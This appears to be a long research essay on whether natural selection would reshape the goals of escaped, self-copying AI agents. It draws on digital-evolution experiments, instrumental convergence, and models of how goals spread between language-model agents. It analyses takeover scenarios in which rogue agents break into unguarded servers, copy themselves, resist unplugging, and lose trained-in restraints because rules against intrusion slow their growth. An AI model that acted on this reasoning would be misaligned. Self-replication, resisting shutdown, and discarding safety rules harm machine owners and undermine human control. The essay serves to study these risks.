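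The length of a cycle is almost as uncertain. At the pace of the Palisade chain from Canada to India, a takeover with s = 0.1 would last about five days. If each agent first had to save for 21 weeks to pay for a copy, as in the earlier blogging example, the same takeover would last about 56 years.

A confined test could measure s directly. Researchers would start two types of agent that differed only in their stated goals, let them compete for the same machines and count them at intervals. The slope of the logarithm of their ratio over time is s, and Chevin notes that direct competition gives a more precise estimate than growing each type separately. The test would also show whether the advantage depended on free hardware, because the slope would then change as the machines filled up.

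## What experiments with digital organisms show

Biologists and computer scientists have studied competition between replicators for decades, using molecules and small programs instead of AI agents. Their experiments show which outcomes selection produces readily and which it rarely produces.

### Replicators that shed what they do not need

In 1967 the molecular biologist Sol Spiegelman and two colleagues put RNA from a virus that infects bacteria into a test tube, along with the enzyme that copies it and a supply of RNA's building blocks. After a short time they moved a small sample to a fresh tube. They did this 74 times, allowing less time as they went, so molecules that copied quickly were more likely to end up in the next tube. By the last transfer the RNA had lost 83% of its length. It copied much faster but could no longer infect a bacterium. The lost parts had carried instructions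 for building the virus, which were unnecessary and slowed copying in a tube where the experimenters supplied everything needed for it.

Programs can shrink in the same way. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes Tierra, a simulated computer with room for 60,000 instructions. The biologist Thomas Ray started it with one hand-written program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Each program got a little processor time in turn, and random errors sometimes changed instructions. When memory was about 80% full, the system began deleting programs, mostly the oldest and those that made the most mistakes.

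Parasites usually appeared within the first few million executed instructions. In one case, a single error changed the marker in front of the copying routine to match the marker for the program's end. The program then measured its own length as 45 instructions and copied only that much. Its offspring had no copying routine, but Tierra let programs run each other's code, so the offspring used a neighbor's. Because they were shorter, they multiplied faster than the full-length programs until too few full-length programs remained nearby to copy them.

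Defenses and new forms of exploitation then evolved, none of which Ray had designed. Some programs 79 instructions long resisted the parasites, but a 51-instruction parasite later overcame their resistance. Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. Later, 61-instruction programs evolved that could copy themselves only next to similar neighbors, and 27-instruction cheaters exploited them.

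Short programs did well because Ray gave each program the same amount of processor time. In runs where processor time rose in proportion to length, the dominant programs stayed near 80 instructions for a long time and then abruptly grew to between 400 and 800. Selection removed code only when the extra length slowed a program's copying. An AI agent's final goal might take up one sentence of an instruction file, and deleting that sentence would save almost nothing. Any larger saving would have to come from no longer spending resources on pursuing the goal, as with the paperclip agent.

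### Complex functions that earn a reward

Avida, a later system, gave extra processor time to programs that did more than copy themselves. In *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003) started each population with 3,600 copies of a 50-instruction program and rewarded programs that performed any of nine logical operations. The simplest operations doubled a program's speed. The hardest, EQU, which marks where the digits of two 32-digit binary numbers match, multiplied it by 32.

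After about 16,000 generations, 23 of 50 populations had evolved EQU. When Lenski and colleagues rewarded only EQU, none of 50 populations evolved it, although more programs arose in these populations on average. EQU had evolved by reusing instructions from simpler operations. In one population that the researchers traced in detail, the first program to perform EQU needed 35 of its 60 instructions for it, and 22 of those also served simpler operations. The mutation just before EQU appeared had more than halved the program's fitness, but EQU did not work without it.

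Blind selection can build complicated abilities when each of several steps toward them is rewarded. In Avida, the experimenters set the rewards, and most of the mutations that completed EQU would have reduced fitness if EQU had not been rewarded. For a self-copying agent, the rewards would be machines, money and safety from deletion, and each small improvement in skill might not bring a little more of them.

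### Self-copying programs from random code

In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) used neither a hand-written ancestor nor rewards. They filled a "soup" with 131,072 random 64-byte strings, to be run as programs in a minimal programming language. In each round, they joined the strings in random pairs, ran each pair as a single program that could rewrite itself, and then separated the halves. Self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds in 40% of the runs.

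Self-copying programs also arose in other languages, including the machine code of a real processor, the Z80. On the Z80, sturdier replicators that used the processor's block-copying instructions usually replaced the first ones. None arose in SUBLEQ, a language with only one instruction. The shortest self-copying program the researchers could write in SUBLEQ was 60 bytes long.

Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs modified themselves and each other. A follow-up by Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026), a group that included some of the same researchers, undercut this explanation. In *BFF*, they developed a test that detects a self-copying program before it has spread, and counted how many programs different methods produced before the first self-copying one appeared.

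| How the programs arose | Average number before the first self-copier |
|---|---|
| Interaction in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with one especially useful number made more common | 94,000 |

Random sampling was better than the soup at producing self-copying programs, as long as it used enough instructions. But interaction mattered for their spread. When Knierim and colleagues restricted the copying of newly combined pieces of code, self-copying programs still appeared but did not take over.

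This dispute about origins matters little for rogue agents, because a person could instruct the first one to copy itself. The takeovers are more relevant, since they happened without anyone choosing which programs to keep. But when Agüera y Arcas and colleagues placed one working self-copier in a fresh soup, it took over within 128 rounds only 22% of the time, because other programs or mutations could destroy it while it was rare.

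### Very small language models

Neural networks can also evolve to copy themselves faster. In *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (Schmidgall, 2021), programs competed for 16 places on a computer. Each program trained a neural network to reproduce the program's code. Over the course of 500 programs, the average time to produce a copy fell from 175 seconds to 41.

In *Self-Replicating Language Models*, Hintze (2026) experimented with language models of about 10,000 to 1.2 million parameters. Each model learned to output the text of a program. Running that program trained a new model to output the same text, and errors in the output acted as mutations. One population of 100 began with a deliberately poor copier. Over 16 generations, the average share of a model's offspring that were exact copies rose from 5.5% to 92%. The gain came from two mutations, one that widened the network and one that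 made it learn faster.

In that experiment a model contributed to later generations only if its copies worked. Hintze had earlier chosen parents by speed alone, and in generation 17 a mutant that barely trained its offspring took 99 of the 100 parent places. Its offspring could not copy themselves, and the population died out in the next generation.

Hintze also followed single lines of descent to see what happened to material that did not affect selection. One line, selected for copying accurately and with little computation, cut its computation more than 20,000-fold and lost its attention layer, the part of a language model that relates the words of a text to each other. A short story it carried, which had no function, shrank from 2,141 bytes to 1,282. Another line carried 100 facts. After 300 steps, 26 of them contained errors, and the model answered only 84 of the 100 questions correctly.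 A third line, which Hintze selected for skill at catching falling blocks, reached a perfect score in 107 steps.

A goal that had no effect on copying might gradually disappear, as the facts did, but only if copying introduced errors. Exact copies of an agent's files would preserve the goal.

Selection can also favor behavior that defeats the apparent purpose of a task. In *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence*, Schmidgall and Hays (2021) let small networks multiply for as long as they survived in video games. In Space Invaders, where the game ends when the last alien dies, the networks evolved to destroy all but one alien and then dodge its shots. In Pong, they held the paddle in a position that kept the rally going forever. The networks started out acting at random, so selection had no earlier goal to displace, but the experiment does show how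 far behavior selected for survival can depart from what a designer would expect.

### Open-ended evolution

*TerraLingua* (2026) describes *open-ended evolution* as evolution that keeps producing new and increasingly complex forms without settling down. *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks* (2025) says that diversity and complexity should have no built-in upper limit, but notes that researchers have not agreed on a definition.

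Mark Bedau, Norman Packard and colleagues developed an early family of measures in the 1990s. These track how long new components persist and compare the result with a version of the system in which selection has no effect. A later toolbox, MODES, measures whether lasting lineages keep changing, whether they include types never seen before, and whether their complexity and diversity increase. *TerraLingua* points out that most definitions require researchers to decide in advance what to examine, even though an open-ended system would produce kinds of novelty that nobody foresaw.

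In the longest Tierra runs completed by 1991, which executed up to 2.86 billion instructions, the dominant programs settled at lengths of about 400 to 800 instructions, although Ray thought that Tierra's evolution was open-ended. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) still calls the creation of credibly open-ended artificial systems an open problem.

Evolution in these systems may stall partly because simple artificial worlds offer programs little to do beyond copying themselves efficiently. Experimenters can add tasks, as in Avida, but programs have little to gain from going beyond those tasks. Ray objected to simulations with fixed goals because their organisms could not "invent their own fitness functions".

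Longer programs also lead to more copying errors. Two Tierra communities died out soon after their programs grew to between 700 and 1,400 instructions, probably because few offspring were copied accurately enough to work.

Selection can remove the variation it needs. In another of Hintze's experiments, models copied their own weights with small random changes. Most populations with the highest rate of change died out, but in twelve of them a mutation disabled the line of code that made the changes. Models with this mutation took over because they had no defective offspring, and the populations stopped evolving.

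### Language models as a source of variants

Random changes usually break ordinary code, but a language model can propose changes that still run. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4.1 mini in this way to evolve programs for Core War, a 1984 game in which programs share a memory and win by crashing their opponents. Programs the model wrote in one attempt beat an average of 1.7% of 294 human-written programs. The researchers then ran 1,000 steps of modification and selection against each human program separately. Together, the resulting specialists beat 89% of the human programs, though a single specialist beat or tied only 28% on average.

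In a second experiment, Kumar and colleagues required each new program to compete against all the earlier winners. The programs steadily improved against human-written opponents they had not met during evolution. But separate runs converged on similar behavior, and change slowed within each run, partly because the design made each new winner a smaller share of the opponents. Language models made the search much more productive but not open-ended, and the experimenters still decided what counted as winning.

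Some recent work makes stronger claims. *TerraLingua* reports open-ended behavior in a population of language-model agents without set objectives. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) describes successors to the Darwin Gödel Machine that can also edit the procedure by which they edit themselves. It calls these systems fully open-ended and reports better performance in several fields. Improvement on chosen tasks is weaker evidence of open-endedness than continued invention without set tasks. New behavior in a population of agents may also come from what the underlying model learned from human writing. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* raises a related question about models that replace human users in Picbreeder, a website for breeding images. Giving the models different personalities might produce lasting novelty or only lead the images to a fixed set of end points.

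### Why computer viruses have not evolved

Computer viruses have spread between real machines since the 1980s, but Ray described them as "capable of self-replication, but fortunately, not evolution". Lenski and colleagues wrote that they need direct intervention to mutate, and Schmidgall considered them incapable of evolving. Exact copying and fragile code, both described earlier, are the obstacles. Some viruses encrypt themselves differently in each copy to avoid detection, but programmers wrote that routine, and the changes do not accumulate into better ways of spreading. These judgments are based on how viruses work, not on a systematic search for evolved ones, so they do not rule out rare exceptions.

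Computer viruses are evidence against the idea that any software that copies itself will evolve. They have spread across a huge number of machines for decades, and defenders have removed the easily detected ones, but viruses have lacked a steady supply of heritable changes that work. Rogue agents that only copied the same files would also lack such changes.

Agents that edited their instructions would have such a supply. Changing a sentence of English rarely stops an agent from running, and a language model can often repair code that an edit has broken. Ray confined Tierra's programs to a simulated computer, partly because a virus that kept evolving might be hard to eradicate.

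### Agents that start out intelligent

The stalled experiments are evidence against the idea that blind selection would make simple digital replicators steadily more capable, but faster or more efficient copying evolved quickly in system after system. Agents built on current language models would also begin with abilities that no Tierra program approached. Selection could favor the agents that devoted more of those abilities to copying, without having to create the abilities first.

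Capable models can also design replicators. When Hintze gave nine leading models a description of what a self-copying program had to do, five wrote one whose offspring could also reproduce. But those programs trained tiny networks, and producing a new large model this way is much harder. Hintze had Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters, train a successor on its own output. After about two days on a data-center processor, the successor's margin above chance on standard tests was only about a third of its parent's. Copying the weights directly would avoid that loss, but selection cannot act on identical copies. Hintze suggests that a lineage could copy its weights and then retrain each copy on a changing, inherited set of texts, but did not test this.

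Even good variants need testing. Kumar and colleagues could simulate thousands of battles to find the better program, but to learn whether an edited copy spread faster, an agent would have to release it on real machines or build a realistic simulation. If those tests were slow or expensive, designing variants intelligently would be less of an advantage.

Agents that started out intelligent would not necessarily stay that way either. If poorly defended machines were plentiful, a smaller model that ran on cheaper hardware might outcopy a more capable one, much as Spiegelman's shortened RNA outcopied the full-length viral RNA. An agent that consisted only of text files and relied on other agents' models would resemble Tierra's 45-instruction parasites, and could spread only while those models remained available. Selection would preserve intelligence where it helped agents spread enough to outweigh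 the need for more expensive hardware, for instance if defenders kept closing the easy routes into machines.

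## Why instrumental convergence can weaken selection on goals

An agent that can plan might copy itself extensively without any history of selection for copying, because copies would help it achieve a goal it already had. *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013) gives the example of a robot whose only goal is to win as many chess games as possible against good players. It cannot win while unplugged, so it has a reason to stop people from unplugging it. Extra computing power would improve its play, so it has a reason to break into other computers. Copies on separate machines would let its project survive the loss of any one machine, and together they might win more games.

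In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) used "drives" for tendencies that advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. Nick Bostrom restated the idea in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) as the *instrumental convergence thesis*, which holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes survival, better technology and more resources. Even an agent that wanted exactly 32 paperclips might gather resources without limit if doing so had no downside, because it could always use more to check its count.

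Instrumental convergence and natural selection both give reason to expect a lot of copying, but for different reasons. Under instrumental convergence, an agent copies itself because it reasons that copies would help it achieve its goals. This would apply even to a single agent with no rivals, on the first day it ran. Selection depends on differences between agents, since those that copy themselves more than others become more common over many generations, whether or not they reason about copying.

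### Equal copying leaves goals alone

Suppose a third of a population of agents want to prove theorems, a third want to play chess, and a third value making copies of themselves as an end in itself. Agents of each type work out that they should copy themselves as fast as they can for now, and each type doubles every week. After twenty weeks the population is about a million times larger, but a third of the agents still have each goal. Because every type grows at the same rate, the covariance between fitness and goal in the Price equation is zero. Writing on AI risk usually treats instrumental convergence as a reason for alarm, and it may well be one, but here it is also a reason to doubt that selection would change the agents' final goals.

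Selection would still remove goals that give an agent no reason to copy itself. LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* mentions an AI that aims to use as few resources as possible, and a weaker AI that destroys itself so that a stronger one with the same goal can take over. Lineages of such agents would not last long among rivals that copied themselves. The remaining goals could still be very diverse.

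A goal can also be replaced by others that are equally fit. If copying sometimes produces agents with new goals that neither help nor hinder copying, one of these goals will occasionally spread through the whole population by chance. A standard result in population genetics is that the average rate of such replacements equals the rate at which these changes arise per copy, regardless of population size. If one copy in 100,000 had a new goal of this kind, the population's goal would change about once every 100,000 generations. The goals of a rogue population could therefore drift far from the original ones without moving toward replication in particular.

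### The cost of another goal

Selection can act on the overhead that Berglas pointed to, meaning the resources an agent spends on something besides copies. If a pure copier doubles each generation and a rival gives up 1% of its growth to work on its own goal, the rival's numbers grow by a factor of 2^0.99, or about 1.986, each generation. After 40 generations, one pure copier has 1.1 trillion descendants and one rival has 830 billion, a ratio of 2^0.4, or about 1.3. If the two types began with equal numbers, they would then make up 57% and 43% of the population.

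| Share of growth spent on another goal | Pure copier's gain over 40 generations | Generations for a pure copier to go from 1 in 10,000 to 99% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.03-fold | about 20,000 |
| 1% | 1.3-fold | about 2,000 |
| 10% | 16-fold | about 200 |

Forty doublings would turn one agent into about a trillion, which would need far more computers than exist, so unbroken growth would end before then. By that point, selection would barely have begun to act against a goal that slows copying only slightly.

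Once growth ends, the ratio stays at about 1.3 if agents can keep the machines they occupy. If machines keep changing hands, and each type wins them in proportion to its copying, the ratio doubles every 100 generations when the rival diverts 1% of its resources from copying. Another thousand generations would multiply it by about a thousand. The rival might also divert more after growth ends, since it had been saving its resources for that moment. If it diverted 10%, the ratio would double every ten generations.

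Merely storing a goal puts an agent at a far smaller disadvantage. A 100-byte sentence stating the goal adds about two billionths to the size of a 27-billion-parameter model stored at 16 bits per parameter. Even if copying time depended only on file size, luck would outweigh selection against that sentence in any population with an effective size below a few hundred million.

### Bostrom and Hanson on endless competition

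*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) describes how competition could gradually eliminate everything people value. The inhabitants of this future are mostly uploads, human minds that run as software and can copy themselves almost instantly. Some uploads outsource arithmetic, language and eventually decisions about their own lives to specialist software. These more efficient uploads outcompete those that prefer to do such things themselves. The result may be an economy of complex structures in which nobody is conscious. In a second scenario, the inhabitants stay conscious but do nothing except dull, repetitive work.

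Bostrom calls agents that keep consciousness and hobbyist interests *eudaemonic*. They might run out of resources and die out, or they might survive without declining in number but make up a shrinking share of the population. Bostrom considers even the second outcome a disaster, because their competitors would use up resources that could have supported worthwhile lives.

Bostrom argues that preventing harmful variants would not be enough to control evolution. Even if copying were exact, minds would change as they learned, gained new abilities or combined parts from other minds. Some of the first uploads would also already want to make as many copies as possible. Bostrom concludes that only a *singleton*, a world order with one decision-making power at the top, could control evolution, because a smaller power that subsidized worthwhile activities would fall behind powers that did not.

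The hobbyists in this account lose because they continually spend resources on their hobbies. Bostrom notes that powers that foresaw their defeat might cut back on such activities in advance, and that individuals might survive by permanently suppressing their inclinations. Both would then resemble the paperclip agent that postpones making paperclips as long as rivals remain.

The economist Robin Hanson makes a more formal argument for endless competition in *Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998). He models colonists who land at an "oasis" such as a star, build up resources there and launch "seeds" toward further oases. Let G be the average number of one colony's seeds that go on to found new colonies. If G were greater than 1 at the leading edge, some colonists could give up their surplus for speed by launching earlier or aiming farther, and they would pull ahead while still maintaining their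 numbers. At a stable leading edge, G is therefore exactly 1. A colony there may launch an enormous number of seeds and expect only one to succeed, because it has given up all its surplus for speed.

Hanson assumes that colonists' values vary or can change, that the race has gone on long enough for selection to dominate, and that nobody enforces property rights in unclaimed oases. The last assumption fits rogue agents reasonably well, since an unguarded server would go to whichever agent broke in first. In *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier* (2008), Hanson writes that the mix of "personalities" among future colonists also depends on how strongly they coordinate. His essay *On Evolved Values* applies the argument to people alive today, who may choose to pursue their present values instead of reproducing as much as possible. If they do, tendencies like theirs will make up a shrinking share of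 future behavior.

### Shulman and Christiano on waiting

The researcher Carl Shulman answered Hanson with a thought experiment about two civilizations that begin to colonize space at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill the universe with happy people, and the Locusts want only to expand. Shulman argued that the Eudaimonians would be almost exactly as competitive, because they could also expand at nearly full speed and start creating happy people only after reaching the most distant galaxies they could. Their probes would have to carry instructions for this last step, and Shulman guessed that the extra mass might slow them by a trillionth. After 10 billion light-years, they would be a hundredth of a light-year behind, which would matter far less than differences in the distances between stars.

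The race to colonize space is finite because the expansion of the universe puts all but a limited number of galaxies out of reach. A tiny handicap that would be decisive in an infinite race may therefore not decide this one. The number of generations also matters. *Space races* points out that Hanson's model allows many generations because settlement distances are small, whereas long-range colonization would involve only a few.

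Hanson agreed that patient colonists could control much of what was left, but said this would take a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman thought it would be easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a human.

In *Why might the future be good?* (2013), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made the argument more general. He argues that anyone who cares about the distant future has reason to survive, gather resources and resist rivals, whatever they want that future to contain. Selection should therefore not favor some values over others among agents that expand whenever expansion is useful, but it does favor patience. For example, patient investors end up with most of the money, and people who care about the next century will use their influence to shape it while others seek victories today.

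According to Christiano, past evolution looks different for two reasons. Animals rarely plan far ahead, so their genes had to supply more immediate desires that led to offspring. Humans also cannot pass on their values reliably, because children form their own. Machines might be able to do both. Christiano adds that if one generation could directly set the values of the next, evolution could act on those values directly. Accurate copying would therefore preserve a goal that doesn't hinder reproduction, but it would also let selection work more efficiently against a goal that does.

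A reader objected that agents with stable values and long-range plans might be too inefficient to survive against other designs. Christiano answered that a competitor unable to reason about the future would be weak in the long run, unless it first won some irreversible victory such as killing everyone else. This exception could be important for rogue agents, because a crude, fast copier might take over most of the poorly defended machines and lock other agents out before its poor planning became a disadvantage.

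Hanson and Christiano agree surprisingly closely about patience. In Hanson's model, colonists in a steadily moving wave have infinite patience for investments whose returns keep up with the wave. They disagree mostly about whether the winners will ever be able to safely stop racing.

### Patience, reasoning and a time to stop

While hardware is plentiful and agents can multiply quickly, even a rather impatient agent will copy itself before pursuing its goal. Suppose an agent could make twice as many paperclips next week if it spent this week copying itself. It will do so if it values a paperclip next week more than half as much as one today. When growth slows to 1% a week, an agent that discounts next week's paperclips by 2% starts production, while one that discounts them by 0.5% keeps copying itself. Selection for patience would therefore become important mainly as spare hardware ran out.

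Reasoning errors can also slow an agent's copying. If an agent that wants copies only as a means to other goals wrongly passes up one in a hundred chances to make one, its population grows by a factor of 1.99 each generation, while the pure copier's doubles. The pure copier would need about 2,750 generations to go from one in 10,000 of all agents to 99%. The pure copier might also make the opposite mistake and copy itself when it should have saved money or stayed hidden. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be better at recognizing which instrumental goals would serve them. If so, selection on final goals should be strongest among early agents and weaken as agents become more capable.

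The assumption that there will be a time to stop transfers least well from space to computers. When a reader asked whether the Eudaimonians could defend their stars against attackers, Shulman replied that the distances were very large, and that the defenders could at least use up a star's resources quickly. Two servers on the internet, however, may be milliseconds apart. If attackers could take an occupied machine at any time, there might never be a time to stop.

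In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi identifies three things that could, in principle, stop competitive pressure: a world government, strong coordination among many parties, or a strong advantage for defenders. The equivalents for rogue agents would be one dominant lineage, a pact among several lineages, and machines that an agent could secure against the rest. Without any of these, Assadi suggests, goals that serve no purpose in competition might eventually disappear, much as whales lost their feet. But feet probably hindered a swimming animal, and a goal that an agent stored but did not act on would hinder it much less.

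Waiting also works only for goals about outcomes. A firm rule against breaking into other people's computers slows an agent's growth in every generation, and the agent can't avoid this by waiting. If the rule cuts growth by a fifth, a variant without it goes from one in 10,000 to 99% of the population in about 100 generations. Many of the restraints that developers train into AI models are rules of this kind. An escaped population could therefore keep a distant final goal, such as proving theorems, but lose the restraints that had made it safe.

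### The orthogonality thesis

Some writers draw a much stronger conclusion, that selection refutes Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He allows for a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

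Like Berglas's argument about the pure copier and the paperclip makers, Freestone's *There is only one goal or drive* attempts a refutation. Freestone regards self-perpetuation as the only real goal, because anything that fails to perpetuate itself disappears before it can accomplish much else. On this view, Bostrom has the order backwards. Making paperclips is the instrumental goal, and an AI will pursue it only if doing so helps the AI to last.

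But an agent can need something to achieve its goal without wanting that thing for its own sake. One of Freestone's readers gave the example of an AI that gets more computing power by satisfying its developers. It could easily end up wanting satisfied developers and not caring about the computing power. Freestone replied, about humans, that people who separate sex from reproduction will start to disappear if enough of them do it. That is true of goals that reduce reproduction, but not of a goal whose holders copy themselves as much as everyone else.

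Even if selection eventually removed every goal except copying, the orthogonality thesis could still be true. The thesis is about which agents are possible, whereas selection affects which ones remain numerous. Dodos, for example, are extinct but were still a possible kind of bird. Bostrom published the argument about eroding values eight years before *The Superintelligent Will*, and the two are consistent. The thesis also doesn't imply that a given goal would be easy to instill in an AI or likely to last. Predicting the goals of a rogue population requires knowing which goals its first agents had and how much each goal reduced their survival or copying.

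### Boudry's doubts about convergence

In his Quillette article *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, Boudry complains that most writers on AI catastrophe rely on instrumental convergence and pay too little attention to natural selection. He quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's summary of the argument: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry thinks this argument rests on contested assumptions about how cognition and motivation are connected, whereas selection is a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures.

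Part of this criticism targets the idea that a drive for dominance comes with intelligence. Bostrom's version does not need such a drive. He avoids Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and notes that people would not normally be said to have a "drive" to file tax returns, though most people with an income have good reason to file them. An agent could likewise copy itself without an urge to do so. It would need a goal that extended into the future, enough skill to see that copies would help, and no stronger reason against making them.

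Real AI agents may not meet those conditions. An agent that forgets its task at the end of a session gains little from having copies later, and a model trained to leave other people's machines alone may have a stronger reason to avoid copying itself than to do it. The Palisade experiment cannot show whether real agents meet the conditions, because its agents were following instructions.

If Boudry is right to doubt instrumental convergence, however, escaped agents have less protection against selection on their goals. Agents that wanted theorems or chess victories would then often fail to copy themselves, and the few that valued copying directly would quickly become a larger share of the population. Under strong convergence, agents would copy themselves rapidly from the start, and their distant final goals would stay mostly intact. Under weak convergence, copying would start more slowly,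 but selection would have more differences in goals to act on. The confined test proposed earlier for measuring s could help tell these cases apart. If convergence is strong, the gap in copying rates between agents with different goals should shrink as researchers repeat the test with more capable models.

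## Goals that spread from agent to agent

Agents can change the goals they start with by adopting goals from other agents, so differences in copying alone don't determine which goals become common. Suppose a theorem-proving agent reads a persuasive message about protecting whales and adds that goal to the instructions it loads at the start of each session. The population then has one more whale-protecting agent, though no agent has copied itself.

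### Memes and how they travel

Richard Dawkins coined the word *meme* in *The Selfish Gene* (1976) for a unit of culture, such as a tune, a catchphrase or a belief, that spreads from person to person by imitation. Dawkins and later the psychologist Susan Blackmore argued that memes compete to be copied much as genes do, and that a meme can succeed without benefiting its carriers. Dawkins's example was priestly celibacy. A gene that made people celibate would soon vanish, but the idea can last for centuries because priests pass it on to boys who are not their sons.

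*Transmissibility* is how readily a goal or idea passes from one agent to another, whereas fitness is how fast the agents themselves multiply. Luigi Luca Cavalli-Sforza and Marcus Feldman, who built mathematical models of culture in the 1970s and 1980s, distinguished three kinds of transmission: *vertical*, from parent to child; *horizontal*, between members of the same generation; and *oblique*, from older people to children who are not their own. A copied instruction file passes a goal on vertically, while a message from an unrelated agent of similar age passes it on horizontally.

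Selection on copying weakens when new agents don't always take their goals from their parents. In the model in *Non-vertical cultural transmission, assortment and the evolution of cooperation*, each newcomer copies its parent's type with some probability and otherwise copies the type of a random member of the parents' generation. If the theorem provers of types A and B start in equal numbers, one round of ordinary copying raises type B's share from 50% to 57%. If four in ten new agents instead take their type from a random agent of the previous round, the share rises only to 54%.

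Having few children is a well-studied example of a human behavior that spreads even though it reduces reproduction. *The cultural evolution of fertility decline* reviews the argument that people imitate successful people who have few children. It also describes a theory that people encourage relatives to have children slightly more than they encourage strangers. Under this theory, norms favoring large families weaken as schools, migration and workplaces bring people into contact with non-relatives. By the same reasoning, goals that slow copying should spread most easily where agents from many lineages talk to each other.

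### When persuasion outweighs slower copying

Let x be the share of agents that hold a certain goal, and suppose that their copies inherit it. Three weekly rates determine what happens to x:

- a is the number of agents each holder converts while nearly all the others lack the goal;
- u is the rate at which holders drop the goal;
- c is the amount by which the goal lowers its holders' logarithmic growth rate.

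The share then changes at the rate

dx/dt = (a − c) × x(1 − x) − u × x

While the goal is rare, its share grows at a rate of about a − c − u per week, so it spreads if a is greater than c + u. *Cultural traits operating in senders are driving forces of cultural evolution* analyzes a similar equation, in which holders of a trait convert others, non-holders talk holders out of it, and holders die.

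Suppose agents without the goal multiply at an exponential rate of 0.3 a week and agents with it at 0.1, so c is 0.2. Each agent with the goal talks to ten others a week and converts one in twenty of those who lack it, so a is 0.5. Agents drop the goal at a rate of 0.1 a week. If agents never talked, the goal's share would halve about every two weeks. With conversation, its share grows at first by a rate of 0.2 a week. Starting from one agent in 10,000, the goal reaches half the population after about 50 weeks and levels off at two thirds.

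Even a goal that completely stopped its holders from copying themselves would spread under these assumptions. In that case, c would be 0.3, the goal would level off at half the population, and the population would grow half as fast as before.

That slowdown would give an advantage to agents that ignored persuasion, because they would keep multiplying at the full rate. In this example, the goal could no longer persist once about a fifth of the agents were immune. Selection can therefore act indirectly against a goal that slows copying, by favoring agents that don't adopt it.

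In the equation, a goal's content matters only through its effects on the three rates. If two goals are equally transmissible and durable, the one that leads to more copying will still spread faster. But transmissibility may vary much more than copying does. An agent can send a message in seconds, whereas setting up a copy could take anywhere from under an hour to several months. A goal that agents find appealing and can restate in a sentence could spread widely without helping its holders multiply. Some goals would also lead their holders to recruit others, which would take messages and attention but need not involve acquiring machines.

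### Agreement among peers

The equation assumes that each conversation has the same chance of success, however many agents already agree. Banerjee and Moghaddas (2026) varied that number in *Coherence-Driven Belief Formation and Population Dynamics of Contagion in LLM Agents*. They told small language models that some of their ten peers had accepted a claim about the next day's temperature in Boston, and recorded the probability that each model would accept it too.

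The probability that an agent accepted a claim stayed low until enough peers agreed, then rose steeply. A plausible claim needed the support of three expert peers, or more than nine unreliable ones, to have an even chance of acceptance. Models told to be very trusting accepted claims from a single peer, while models told to be highly skeptical never did. In simulated groups of 30 agents, claims reached 67% of agents on average when an agent's contacts also tended to be in contact with one another, compared with 43% in more random networks. Banerjee and Moghaddas also added agents that would never give up the claim, continuing until the whole group believed it. When they gradually removed these agents, the others still believed the claim.

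These were factual claims, and an agent might be slower to change its goals than its factual beliefs. If agents also adopt a goal only when enough others share it, a lone agent with a new goal would convert almost nobody. A lineage with several copies could reach that threshold by itself, unless other agents counted the copies as a single source. Copying would then make a goal easier to pass on to other agents, and the two ways of spreading would reinforce each other.

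### Drift along chains of models

A goal can also change as agents restate it. Perez, Kovač and colleagues (2024) had language models pass texts along chains of 50 steps in *When LLMs Play the Telephone Game*. They used six models, 20 starting texts and three tasks: rephrasing the text, taking inspiration from it, or continuing it. They ran each combination five times, for a total of 1,800 chains.

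They compared each text's score for properties such as length and positivity at the start and end of its chain. If two texts began 100 points apart on some scale and typically ended 20 points apart, the strength of attraction would be 0.8. A strength of 1 would mean that every text ended at the same value. Attraction was stronger when the task allowed more freedom. Toxic language disappeared quickly in nearly all chains, while positivity changed little when models only rephrased the texts.

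A model's first response did not always predict where a chain would end. In one comparison, Mistral-7B's texts were less toxic than Llama3-8B's after one step but much more toxic after nine. In a preliminary 50-agent chain in *Cultural evolution in populations of Large Language Models* (2024), stories passed through several agents unaltered and then changed in bursts.

These experiments used models that are now old, and the texts were not goals that the models acted on. But the experiments show that repeated transmission can change a population's texts in a consistent direction even when the texts don't compete. In the Price equation, such a change counts as a difference between parents and successors, not as selection. A harsh goal might become milder just from being restated, even if agents were equally likely to adopt the harsh and mild versions.

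### Experiments with ideas that agents pass on

In *Mind Viruses*, Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026) studied ideas and goals that lead the agents holding them to pass them on. They had a language model repeatedly revise a set of candidate texts and kept the versions that spread best, so they selected directly for transmissibility.

In one experiment, six agents worked on a shared coding project, and one of them held a particular idea from the start. Enthusiasm for whale welfare spread among agents running on Claude Haiku 4.5, and in one run they began writing software to translate whale calls. Support for AI supremacy or for the dominance of a particular country spread among Gemini 3 Flash agents but generally not among Haiku agents. Across the experiments, harmful ideas tended to spread less well than benign ones.

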